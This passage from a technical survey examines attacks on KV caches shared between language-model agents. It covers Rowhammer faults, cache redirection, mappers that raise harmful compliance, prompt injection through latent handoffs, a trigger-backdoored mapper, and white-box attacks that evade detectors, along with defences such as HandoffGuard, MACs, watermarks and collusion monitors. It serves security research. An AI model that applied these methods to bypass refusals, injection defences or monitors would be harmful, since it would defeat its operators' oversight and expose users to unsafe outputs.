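Services that reuse passages in this way often recompute part of the cache to preserve accuracy, which also weakens the attack. On one set of questions, the attack's average success rate fell from 89% when the service recomputed 10% of the reused cache to 39% when it recomputed half. However, recomputing half loses much of the time saved by reuse, and an attacker who plans for recomputation succeeds more often.

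An attacker could also alter the stored state through hardware faults. In a Rowhammer attack, someone who shares a machine with the victim accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated single flipped bits in shared cache blocks. Flips at 13 of the 16 positions in a stored number almost never caused a collapse, but they could change the wording of fluent answers. In one case, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The attacker would have little control over such changes. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that replacing whole spans, as History Swapping does, requires much more access than one hardware fault.

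A fault can also make a model read the wrong cached vectors without altering the vectors themselves. vLLM keeps a table that records which cache blocks belong to each request. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) changed an entry in this table so that a victim's request read blocks from the attacker's request. In 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered responses recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question. The researchers also demonstrated the redirection with real Rowhammer faults. The vLLM team confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch.

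These attacks make it harder to protect a cache just by checking that it has not changed. A watermark such as the one in *KVMARK* (2026) is meant to reveal tampering in transit. But in HijackKV the service computes the contaminated cache itself, so checking the vectors alone would not detect the contamination. The service would also have to verify that the text before the passage is the same now as when it made the cache.

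## Passing hidden state between different models

In LatentMAS, one agent can read another's KV cache because both run the same model. Different models store different keys and values for the same sentence, and they often have different numbers of layers. To pass a cache between them, a developer needs a mapper, a learned function that converts one model's KV cache into a form the other can read.

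Baser and colleagues illustrate the risk with a coding assistant. A user asks it to fix a bug, and the bug report links to a web page. The main agent runs a large model that its developer has trained to ignore instructions planted in files and web pages. To save money, the main agent has a subagent with a cheaper model read the page. Coding assistants already delegate like this, with the subagent sending back a written summary. In a latent handoff, the subagent processes the task and the page, a mapper converts the subagent's cache, and the main agent writes the patch from the result.

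The main agent can use details from the page because it answers from the converted cache. Suppose a source model S processes the text x and a target model T answers. Normally T would use its own cache, C_T(x). After a handoff it uses

M(C_S(x)) ≈ C_T(x)

where M is the mapper. The main agent's training against planted instructions shaped how it processes a page, but in this case the subagent has done the processing.

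### How developers fit a mapper

The simplest mappers use linear regression. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, ran both models on 500 passages of educational web text, which gave them matching vectors from the two models for every token. If X holds the source's vectors, with one row per token, and Y holds the target's, the conversion is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

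where λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Multiplying a new source vector by W gives an estimate of the target's vector. The researchers fitted separate matrices for the keys and values in each part of the target, using the source layers that predicted them best. Keys also record each token's position, so the mapper removes that information first and adds it back in the target's format. Neither model's weights change.

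For a handoff from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, this mapper explained 79% of the variation in the target's keys and 65% in its values. The larger model kept 97.6% of its normal accuracy across five tests, and converting the cache was 4 to 25 times faster than having the model process the text. Of the six pairs that Heo and colleagues tried, four kept 73–98% of the target's accuracy and two kept less than 45%. Replacing the regression with a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), helped the two weak pairs a great deal on the one test the researchers repeated.

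*CacheBridge* (2026) also fits its maps with both models frozen, for models of one family that share a tokenizer. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) describes SwaT, which works between families. SwaT lines up the two models' tokens by their position in the text, and a trained network then writes the target's cache. The network is trained both to match the cache that the target would have computed and to make the target predict the right continuation. Combined with a method for compressing caches, SwaT was on average 40% more accurate than text summaries of the same length, and four times as fast.

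An earlier design, *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), combines the source's cache with one that the target computes from the text. The target therefore still reads all of the text, which is slower but avoids the situation in the coding example.

### Why accuracy on ordinary text does not ensure safe behaviour

A regression minimises the average error over its training text, and a few passages of educational prose contain little that a model would refuse. Suppose one direction in a model's hidden-state values separates requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and accounts for 1% of the variation on ordinary text. A mapper could lose that direction completely and still explain 99% of the variation.

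Even ordinary abilities do not survive the transfer equally well. When Heo and colleagues passed caches from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, the larger model kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage, but only 18% of its accuracy on maths problems. Across 12 handoffs, the quality of the fit did not predict how much accuracy the receiving model kept on the passage-ending task (a correlation of −0.20). It mattered more whether the errors fell in directions that the receiving model's attention uses. The evaluation included no safety tests.

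Even a perfect mapper would pose a risk, because it would accurately convert whatever the source had computed. If the source's cache represents a harmful request as one to answer, so will the converted cache. Refusals can also carry over. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Rasymas (2026) converted caches between two recent Qwen models and matched the target's normal performance, except in 6% of cases, where the target inherited a refusal from the source.

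### Handoffs with no attacker

Baser and colleagues tested both problems in November 2026. Their framework, CHASM, sorts attacks by whether they exploit the input, the source model, the mapper or repeated handoffs. They used three model families, with a smaller source and a larger target in each, and four types of mapper (regression, MLP, CacheBridge and SwaT). They fitted every mapper once on educational web text, the published default, and once on chat conversations, for a total of 24 settings.

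The researchers first sent 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, through each handoff without any attack, and a classifier judged whether the target complied. They compared each verdict with the one for the target's answer when it read the same request itself, using a paired test that counts only the requests where the verdict changed. For example, if 40 verdicts changed and 30 of those changed towards compliance, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.2% of the time.

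The handoff alone significantly raised harmful compliance in 13 of the 24 settings. The table gives the range across the eight mappers in each family and the results with an untrusted source, which are described below.

| Family | Target alone | Source alone | Change after handoff, normal source | Change after handoff, untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B to 32B) | 18.8% | 23.3% | −7.5 to +12.5 points | +33.3 to +42.5 points |
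| Llama 3 (3B to 8B) | 30.0% | 24.6% | −15.8 to +16.7 points | +16.3 to +40.0 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B to 14B) | 25.0% | 28.8% | +2.5 to +24.6 points | +23.8 to +45.4 points |

In seven of the 13 settings, the target also complied significantly more often than the source did on its own. With one SwaT mapper, Ministral complied with 49.6% of requests, although neither model exceeded 29% alone. The mapper must have caused most of that increase, since the source's own compliance rate was too low to explain it.

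Mappers can also lower harmful compliance. Four of the eight Llama mappers did so significantly, in one case from 30.0% to 14.2%, which is below either model's own rate. The target refused about as many safe requests as before, so it had not simply started refusing everything. Only two of the four reductions persisted when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

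General loss of ability does not explain these changes. Every mapper made the target less accurate, but the mappers that reduced accuracy the most did not raise compliance the most. If anything, larger drops in accuracy went with smaller increases in compliance.

### An untrusted source model

To simulate a source that had been tampered with or was run by another company, Baser and colleagues replaced each source with a public copy modified to stop refusing. They kept the target and the deployed mapper unchanged and sent plain harmful requests.

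Harmful compliance rose in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points. On StrongREJECT, a second set of harmful requests, the targets complied with at most 2.2% of requests when they read them themselves. The untrusted source raised compliance by 16.0 to 64.9 points.

This increase comes mainly from modifying the source model. With the same mapper, the modified copy raised compliance by 16 to 48 points more than the normal source model did. One modified Qwen3-14B answered 187 HarmBench requests that Qwen3-32B refused on its own. After the handoff, Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them.

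Qwen3-32B kept much of its general ability, scoring 69.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 76.8% on the school maths problems in GSM8K. It scores 79.2% and 92.0% when it reads the questions itself. A handoff from a normal source lowers its scores nearly as much, so an operator who had accepted that loss would see little sign of tampering in routine tests of ability. With a normal source, Ministral held up about as well, but Llama lost between 14 and 46 points on the maths problems, depending on the mapper.

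The handoff lets someone who already has a model that never refuses get harmful requests answered by a larger and more capable one, instead of asking their own model directly. The mapper weakens the larger model somewhat. Users who had no part in the tampering can also get answers that the operator expected the target to refuse.

### Other ways to exploit a handoff

An attacker who can only send text can wrap a harmful request in a published jailbreak template, which is standard wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Some templates that the target mostly resisted on its own worked well across a handoff, gaining up to 69.2 points. Template attacks usually gained more through mappers fitted on chat conversations, the natural choice for a developer of a chat system.

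Switching a session back and forth between two models converts the cache again each time. In 16 of the 24 settings, repeated conversion alone raised harmful compliance significantly, by up to 38.8 points. After six conversions, accuracy on maths problems had also fallen by at least 28 points in every case. Real sessions would usually include new text between switches, and the researchers did not test whether this would weaken or strengthen the effect.

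Attackers who knew the weights of both models and the mapper could optimise their requests for the whole handoff, and succeeded up to 92.5% of the time.

The mapper itself can contain a backdoor. Baser and colleagues poisoned the data used to fit the default Qwen mapper so that a trigger raised harmful compliance from 20.8% to between 38.3% and 49.2%. Without the trigger, the poisoned mapper produced fewer harmful answers than a clean one (about 14% against 22%), so a safety audit that lacked the trigger would have rated it safer.

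An observer who knows the target model can also recover the original text from a mapped cache by comparing the cache's first-layer vectors with those for every token in the model's vocabulary. With the default Qwen mapper, this method recovered every name, diagnosis and other private detail in 500 synthetic records.

### Prompt injection across a handoff

The experiment closest to the coding assistant used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted content. The subagent, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model, processed the user's task and content containing a planted instruction. Its cache then passed through a mapper to Meta-SecAlign-8B.

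Baser and colleagues used two tests. In AlpacaFarm, the planted instruction was to output a fixed word, and the attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. In TaskTracker, the content included another task, such as a coding request or a harmful question, and an AI judge decided whether the model had carried it out.

| Model that processed the content | Model that answered | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
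|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened 8B | Hardened 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary 3B, four default mappers | Hardened 8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Ordinary 3B, worst mapper for each test | Hardened 8B | 44.2% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary 8B, no mapper | Hardened 8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary 8B | Ordinary 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary 3B | Ordinary 3B | 42.7% | 20.4% |

The row without a mapper is the most informative because it involves no conversion error. The hardened and ordinary 8B models are similar enough that one can read the other's cache directly. The hardened model still obeyed 31.9% of the AlpacaFarm injections, nearly as many as the ordinary model obeys on its own, while its knowledge and maths scores stayed about the same. Most of its defence therefore seems to depend on the hardened model processing the content itself, so even an ideal mapper would probably not restore that defence.

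Some mappers may make models more likely to obey injections. With the worst mapper on AlpacaFarm, the hardened model obeyed 44.2% of injections, but the 3B model that read the content obeys 42.7% on its own, so the hardened model may mostly have inherited that weakness. With the same mapper, the ordinary 8B model obeyed 54.0%, which is clearer evidence because neither ordinary model obeys that many alone.

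At the other extreme, the hardened model followed only 1.9% of AlpacaFarm injections through one of the chat-fitted mappers. This low rate was not a sign of resistance, because for one kind of injection the model refused the user's whole request about half the time or more.

The researchers reused mappers fitted for the ordinary 8B model. A mapper fitted for the hardened model using examples of untrusted content might preserve more of the defence, although the result without a mapper gives little reason to expect a large improvement. The tests show that a planted instruction can control what the hardened model writes, but they covered only single answers to short tasks, not editing code or using tools.

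Anyone who opens the web page can read the planted instruction, but the main agent receives its effect only as vectors, which a text filter cannot check.

These attacks also require much less access than tampering with a cache directly. The author of a web page only has to publish it, and the supplier of an untrusted source model only has to get it adopted. The attacker doesn't have to write any values in the cache, because the source model computes them all in the normal way. A signature would correctly show that nobody had changed the cache after it was computed, but it can't show that the source model is trustworthy.

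### How HandoffGuard corrects a cache

Baser and colleagues first tried adding refusals to the data used to fit the mapper. With an untrusted Qwen source, this cut harmful compliance from 51.6% to about 32%, still above the target's own 20.5%. VReparo, an existing method that moves the converted values closer to the target's normal ones, worked well against one template but did not stop an untrusted source. The researchers then built HandoffGuard, which learns from a hostile source how to restore the target's normal replies.

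The guard sits between the mapper and the target. For each token and layer, it takes the converted key k and value v and adds a correction:

[k; v] ← [k; v] + r · U g(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖])

The guard first scales the key and value to a standard size. The matrix D then compresses them to 64 numbers, a simple nonlinear function g transforms those, and U expands the result back to full size. The factor r scales the correction to match the size of the token's vectors. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing.

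To train the guard, the researchers gave the target a prompt directly and recorded the first 32 tokens of its reply. They then sent the same prompt through a source and the mapper, and adjusted D and U to bring the target's next-token probabilities closer to those it had when it read the prompt itself. They alternated between the normal source and one modified to stop refusing. The 1,000 prompts included harmful, harmless and borderline requests. The target answers harmless requests helpfully when it reads them directly, so the guard does not simply learn to make the target refuse.

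In use, the guard corrects the cache once, before the target answers. On long prompts, this takes 3.6–8.2% of the time the target would need to process the text itself, so the handoff still saves most of that time.

A stronger version of the guard also trains against small adversarial changes to the source's input. The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench with an untrusted source. The last column shows the results after an attacker trained the source further to defeat the stronger guard.

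| Target | Reads the request itself | No guard | Standard guard | Stronger guard | Stronger guard, source trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |

The standard guard brought every target within 4.5 points of its normal rate. Compared with an unguarded handoff, it lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and raised scores on maths problems. The targets refused about as many safe requests as they do on their own. The stronger guard made the targets too cautious. Llama's refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 14.0%, and it refused 87.4% of harmless requests involving role-play.

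The researchers tested the guard on the same untrusted models they used to train it, so these results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The guard can also lose much of its effect with a different mapper. When the researchers replaced Qwen's regression mapper with CacheBridge, compliance under the stronger guard was 33.8%, and it fell to 19.6% only after they retrained the guard. On Llama, the guards made one kind of jailbreak template more successful.

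The attack in the last column requires the guard's weights. When the attacker trained the source model the same way but without those weights, the target complied less often than normal in both model families tested.

To find out how the attack got past the guard, the researchers measured the target's activations along a direction associated with refusal. The original untrusted source weakened this signal, and the guard restored it almost to normal. The specially trained source left the signal strong but made the target begin its reply as if it had already agreed, and the target then complied.

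HandoffGuard does not restore the defence against planted instructions. With Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target, the standard version cut successful AlpacaFarm injections from 29.6% to 10.0%, largely by making the model refuse. With the guard, the model refused 24.2% of inputs containing an injection, up from 7.4% without it, and none of the clean inputs. The stronger version stopped every injection, but the model refused 94% of inputs with injections and 18% of clean ones. In the coding example, that would prevent the hijacking but often leave the user without a patch. The researchers trained the guard on harmful requests, and training it on injections might work better.

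### How widely such handoffs are used

Large services already move caches between machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard to process prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another, and NVIDIA's *KV Cache Transfer* documents software that sends the cache from the first set to the second. This transfer requires no mapper if both sets run the same model.

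Handoffs between different models are at a much earlier stage. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) proposes mapping as one of several options for a service that directs requests to different models. Baser and colleagues cite a company, OneTriangle, that already offers converted caches as a hosted service and fits mappers to its customers' data. Baser and colleagues' coding assistant is not a documented product. It combines cache conversion with the kind of delegation that real assistants do in text.

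Published mappers also convert the source's whole context at once. None lets a main agent process its trusted instructions itself and then attach a converted cache for the web page alone. Baser and colleagues doubt that doing so would preserve the injection defence, because the subagent would still process the page.

The savings give developers a reason to adopt mappers anyway, especially for long conversations. Many recent open models store their context in formats that earlier mappers could not convert. Rasymas extended the method to several of these formats, in models with 16 to 48 billion parameters. With 64,000 tokens of context, the targets began to answer 19 to 47 times sooner than if they had processed the text again. It is still a hypothesis that the same methods work for models with more than 300 billion parameters.

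## Checking hidden state before an agent uses it

An agent cannot read a KV cache that another agent sends it, but it can check the cache by reading any text that came with it, looking for abnormal vectors, or asking for proof of who made it and that nobody has changed it since. Brito and Baquero (2026) tried all three checks on the same team of agents in *When Latent Agents Lie*.

### A team that sends text and caches together

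The system has a planner that works out what evidence a question needs, several specialists that each study a different part of the evidence, and a coordinator that gives the answer. Each specialist sends the coordinator a short written statement and its full KV cache, which includes a few steps of wordless reasoning like those in LatentMAS. In a text-only version, the coordinator gets just the statements.

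The main test used 65 questions adapted from HiddenBench, which splits the evidence so that no specialist has all of it. With Qwen3-4B, answers exactly matched the correct one on 22 questions (0.338) with caches and 15 (0.231) with text. The difference could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.015 to +0.231. A larger test on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA gives much better evidence of a gain, with exact match rising from 0.244 to 0.450.

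The coordinator relied on individual caches. In a separate run, it answered 21 HiddenBench questions correctly, and for 10 of them there was at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. However, the caches were large, averaging 279 megabytes per HiddenBench question.

### Reading the visible message

Brito and Baquero first had one specialist argue in words for a chosen wrong answer. The coordinator gave that answer on 27 of the 65 questions. In this set of runs, exact match fell from 0.323 without an attack to 0.231 with it, a drop that could be due to chance.

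The figure of 27 overstates the steering. Only nine of the 21 previously correct answers became wrong, so at least 18 of the 27 were on questions the coordinator already got wrong without the attack. It may have given the attacker's answer to some of those anyway, but Brito and Baquero do not report how often it did.

A verifier then read the statements and could exclude a specialist, along with its cache, before the coordinator answered. It excluded 33 of the 65 lying specialists (51%) and 89 of the 188 honest ones (47%), which is little better than chance. Exact match fell further, to 0.200.

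Statements help even less when the attacker changes only the cache. Brito and Baquero replaced one specialist's wordless reasoning with random vectors or multiplied it by eight, without changing its statement. Both changes reduced exact match to zero. With the verifier, the scores were 0.154 and 0.138, less than half the normal level.

### Looking for abnormal vectors

Those two changes also make the vectors unusually large, so a check on size can catch them. For each specialist, Brito and Baquero divided the size of the keys from its wordless reasoning by the median for the other specialists. They rejected at most one specialist per question, and only if this ratio was above 1.25. The filter caught the altered cache on all 65 questions under both attacks and rejected none of the 253 unaltered caches. Exact match returned to 0.338 and 0.385. They chose the threshold after the fact, but the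 filter also worked on the full HotPotQA set.

An attacker who knows about the filter can choose a harmful direction u and rescale it to the size of the original vector z:

z′ = (‖z‖ / ‖u‖) u

A random direction of normal size did no damage, and neither did wordless reasoning copied from another question. But a white-box attacker computed gradients through the coordinator to find a harmful direction of normal size. Exact match fell from 0.323 to 0.077, leaving five correct answers, and the filter rejected none of the 65 altered caches. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same attack cut the score from 0.470 to 0.160, and the filter again rejected none.

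This attack damaged the model's answers by making the correct one less likely, but it didn't aim for a particular wrong answer, so it does not show that an attacker could steer the model. It also needed new gradients for every question, and a single change reused on all the questions did no harm.

Brito and Baquero also trained a detector to spot malicious caches. When the attacker optimised against the detector as well, the detector rejected no malicious caches. Exact match was 0.092, slightly worse than the 0.108 they got by excluding specialists at random.

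Wang and colleagues tested a broader filter against their own steering-direction attack, comparing the size of the hidden state at every layer with its usual size in clean runs. The filter caught 94% of handoffs altered along a PCA direction at strength 2 and all of them at strength 4, with false alarms on about 4% of clean handoffs. But when they added a learned direction to an agent's own activations, it flagged only about 5% of cases, roughly its false-alarm rate, even at strength 8. None of these attacks was designed to evade the filter.

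False alarms also add up. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of handoffs and its errors are independent, a team with three handoffs per question will see at least one false alarm on about 14% of questions.

### How a message authentication code works

A receiver can simply check that the vectors are the ones the sender produced, without judging their contents. A hash function helps by turning data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, which changes completely if one number in the cache changes. A fingerprint alone is not enough, because an attacker who replaces the cache can compute a matching fingerprint.

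A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key K that only the sender and receiver know. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message M, then sends the message and tag together:

T = MAC(K, M)

The receiver computes the tag again from the message it received and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered message. HMAC, a standard kind of MAC, applies a hash function H twice:

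T = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ M))

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and K₁ and K₂ are two values derived from K. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024) explain in the draft NIST standard *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* that a valid tag shows that somebody who knows the key made it for this exact message. It does not show that the message is true or safe. Unlike a digital signature, it also cannot prove to an outsider which of the two key holders made the tag.

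Brito and Baquero used HMAC with SHA-256. Their tag covers

- the specialist's identity
- the question and session
- the model
- a hash of the written statement
- the format of the vectors
- a hash of the vectors themselves.

Including the statement stops an attacker from pairing a genuine cache with a different statement, and including the session stops them from reusing the cache in another session.

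The check accepted 774 of 774 honest caches and rejected 295 of 295 altered ones. A perfect score is expected, since guessing a valid 256-bit tag is practically impossible, so the test mainly shows that the software worked. Brito and Baquero had not saved the full caches from their earlier runs and used recorded metadata instead. In separate tests on actual vectors, the check rejected a change to a single number, a tag from the wrong session and a tag made with the wrong key.

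The coordinator still has to answer after a rejection. On HiddenBench, its exact match score was 0.338 when it ignored the rejected specialist and 0.185 when it used the specialist's written statement instead. On the 100 HotPotQA questions, the scores were 0.450 and 0.460, respectively. With either approach, an attacker who can corrupt caches in transit can still deprive the coordinator of some evidence.

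### Genuine caches in the wrong place

An attacker may not need to alter a cache if they can send a genuine one to the wrong agent. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave a sender made-up facts that the receiver needed to answer a multiple-choice question, then swapped caches between questions. With Qwen3-8B, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the answer to the question the cache came from. With a control cache containing irrelevant facts, 21–23% matched.

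When the receiver could solve the problem alone, the swap made almost no difference. On medical exam questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Replay is therefore most dangerous when the receiver depends on the sender for facts. An attacker with a collection of old caches might then be able to steer an answer by choosing which one to resend.

Shared cache stores can cause the same kind of mix-up by accident, for example when a company runs one base model with several LoRA adapters for different tasks. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* reports that three connectors between vLLM and shared cache stores leave the adapter out of the lookup key. Reusing a cache made with the wrong adapter cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64. Adding the missing details to the key prevented this and slowed retrieval by at most 0.34 milliseconds. A MAC tag needs to cover these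 details too, because a MAC protects only what its tag covers.

### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK*, published in November 2026, describes a watermark that puts the proof of origin in the vectors themselves. The operator holds a master secret and derives a separate key for each agent. At every layer, the agent's key selects 16 of the 128 positions in the key vectors and 16 in the value vectors. It also generates a pattern of plus and minus signs, σ, which differs for each token and attention head. The agent adds a small amount α to each selected number v, with the sign from the pattern:

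ṽ = v + ασ

To check a cache, the operator regenerates the signs and multiplies by them. Since σ² = 1,

σṽ = σv + α

The term σv is positive about as often as negative, so it largely cancels when the operator averages over many numbers, leaving α. Someone without the key cannot undo the signs, so averaging the numbers directly cancels the added amounts. The check turns the operator's average into a score, which is near zero if the mark is absent.

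The researchers ran 500 school maths problems through a LatentMAS team of four agents, with three handoffs per problem. All 1,500 handoffs passed, so there were no false alarms. The lowest score was 0.291, and the threshold was 0.01. When they checked the same caches with wrong keys, no score exceeded 0.007.

The watermark had little effect on accuracy, which rose by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on three sets of problems and fell by 2.0 on 300 medical questions. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. The added delay could be a bigger problem. For a cache of only 14 tokens, adding the mark took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154. The time grows in proportion to length, so a cache of 1,000 tokens would need about 16 seconds to mark and 11 to check. The researchers expect better code to reduce these times substantially.

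When an agent always used the same key, all 500 replayed caches passed the check. Only one in 500 passed when the key was derived partly from the question. A cache replayed from an earlier run on the same question would still carry a valid mark, because the key would be the same.

### Why a surviving mark does not rule out tampering

The check in *KVMARK* would have accepted the altered caches in the paper's tests, including those altered by the steering-direction attack from Wang and colleagues. The paper reports 100% detection under every alteration, but "detection" means that the score stayed above 0.01, and a cache with such a score passes under the paper's own rule.

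| Change to the keys and values | Average score | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Harmless rounding to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Steering direction, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Steering direction, strength 4 | 0.287 | 1.0% |
| Random noise, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold high enough to reject a typical cache altered at strength 2 would also reject a typical rounded one, and rounding does no harm. A MAC would reject every changed cache in the table, including the rounded one, so an operator who compresses caches in transit would have to compute the tag after compression.

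The researchers also tried to remove the mark, for example by zeroing some positions or adding a second watermark. The mark survived, so it can help show where a cache came from. But an attacker who wants an altered cache to pass the check has no reason to remove the mark.

The test that located altered layers has a similar weakness. The researchers added noise to the values in layers 19 to 35 and compared each layer's score with the score from an unaltered copy of the same cache. Over 500 examples, the scores fell significantly in all 17 altered layers and did not change in the other 19. But anyone with a clean copy can find the altered layers by comparing the values directly. Without one, a defender would have to know each layer's normal range well enough to notice a drop as small as 0.014. The paper suggests this approach but does not test it.

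### When the sender is compromised

A compromised specialist has its own key, so it can attach a valid tag to a malicious cache. Brito and Baquero say that their MAC does not cover this case. *KVMARK* claims that its watermark does, because a compromised agent cannot make a valid mark without the secret key. But every agent holds the key for its own mark, and when the paper describes possible attackers, it calls the protection against such an agent partial.

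That partial protection comes from checking the marks of earlier agents. In a LatentMAS chain, each agent adds to the cache it received, so the planner's mark should still be there when the last agent gets the cache. The mark was present in all 500 normal runs. When the second agent discarded the planner's work and marked made-up content with its own key, the planner's mark appeared in only three of 500 runs.

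This check catches an agent that discards earlier work. If an agent instead keeps the earlier cache and adds malicious vectors to the end, every mark stays in place and the check cannot detect the attack, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Agents normally add to the end of the cache, so this attack should be no harder to carry out than discarding earlier work. The check also cannot detect an attack by the first agent in a chain, which has no earlier marks to preserve.

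The operator can also recompute the cache and compare the results if it has the sender's model and input text. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a check for computations that an outside provider runs. The check allows small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) proposes arithmetic that gives identical results on different machines, but notes that repeating all the work cancels the savings.

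The operator could instead recompute a random sample of handoffs. If it recomputes 5% of them, a sender who tampers with one handoff has a 95% chance of going undetected, but that chance falls to about 8% if the sender tampers with 50.

A monitor can also measure how a hidden message changes the receiver's behaviour. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated auctions where some agents secretly cooperated to keep bids low. Their monitor first scores how unusual the message is, then compares the receiver's likely bids with those it would make if the message were blocked or replaced with a neutral one. Finally, it looks for unusual internal features.

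When all the agents ran the same model, the score for unusual messages averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison of bids averaged 0.81, and using all the steps in sequence reached 0.99. The full sequence reached 0.85 when the agents ran different models. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, the comparison of bids alone separated the cases perfectly, while the score for unusual messages was between 0.50 and 0.67.

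The test conditions were favourable. The attack used one fixed hidden message, and the researchers told the receiver to work out its strategic meaning. The monitor also had a matching harmless run for comparison and advance information that lower bids were harmful. In most tasks, a message that changes the answer may be useful rather than harmful, as the honest specialists' caches were on HiddenBench.

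### Threats and checks

An honest sender can also pass on an attack without knowing it, like the subagent that reads a malicious web page in the coding example from Baser and colleagues. Recomputing the subagent's cache would give the same vectors, so it would not reveal the attack. A defence has to address how the cache affects the receiver's behaviour, which HandoffGuard tries to do by correcting the cache. LCGuard, which *KVMARK* mentions as related work, transforms caches to make private inputs harder to recover, but it does not check for tampering.

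| Threat | Visible message | Abnormal vectors | MAC | KVMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration in transit | Misses it if the text stays the same | Catches crude changes but missed the white-box attack | Catches any change | Accepted changes that ruined accuracy |
| Replay of a genuine cache | Not tested | Missed reasoning copied from another question | Catches it if the tag covers a unique session | Catches nearly all caches from other questions, but not an earlier run of the same one |
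| Malicious sender | Little better than chance against lies | Catches crude changes but missed the white-box attack | Does not help | Catches only a sender that discards earlier agents' work |
| Honest sender that read malicious content | Helps only if the message reveals the attack | Not tested | Does not help | Does not help |
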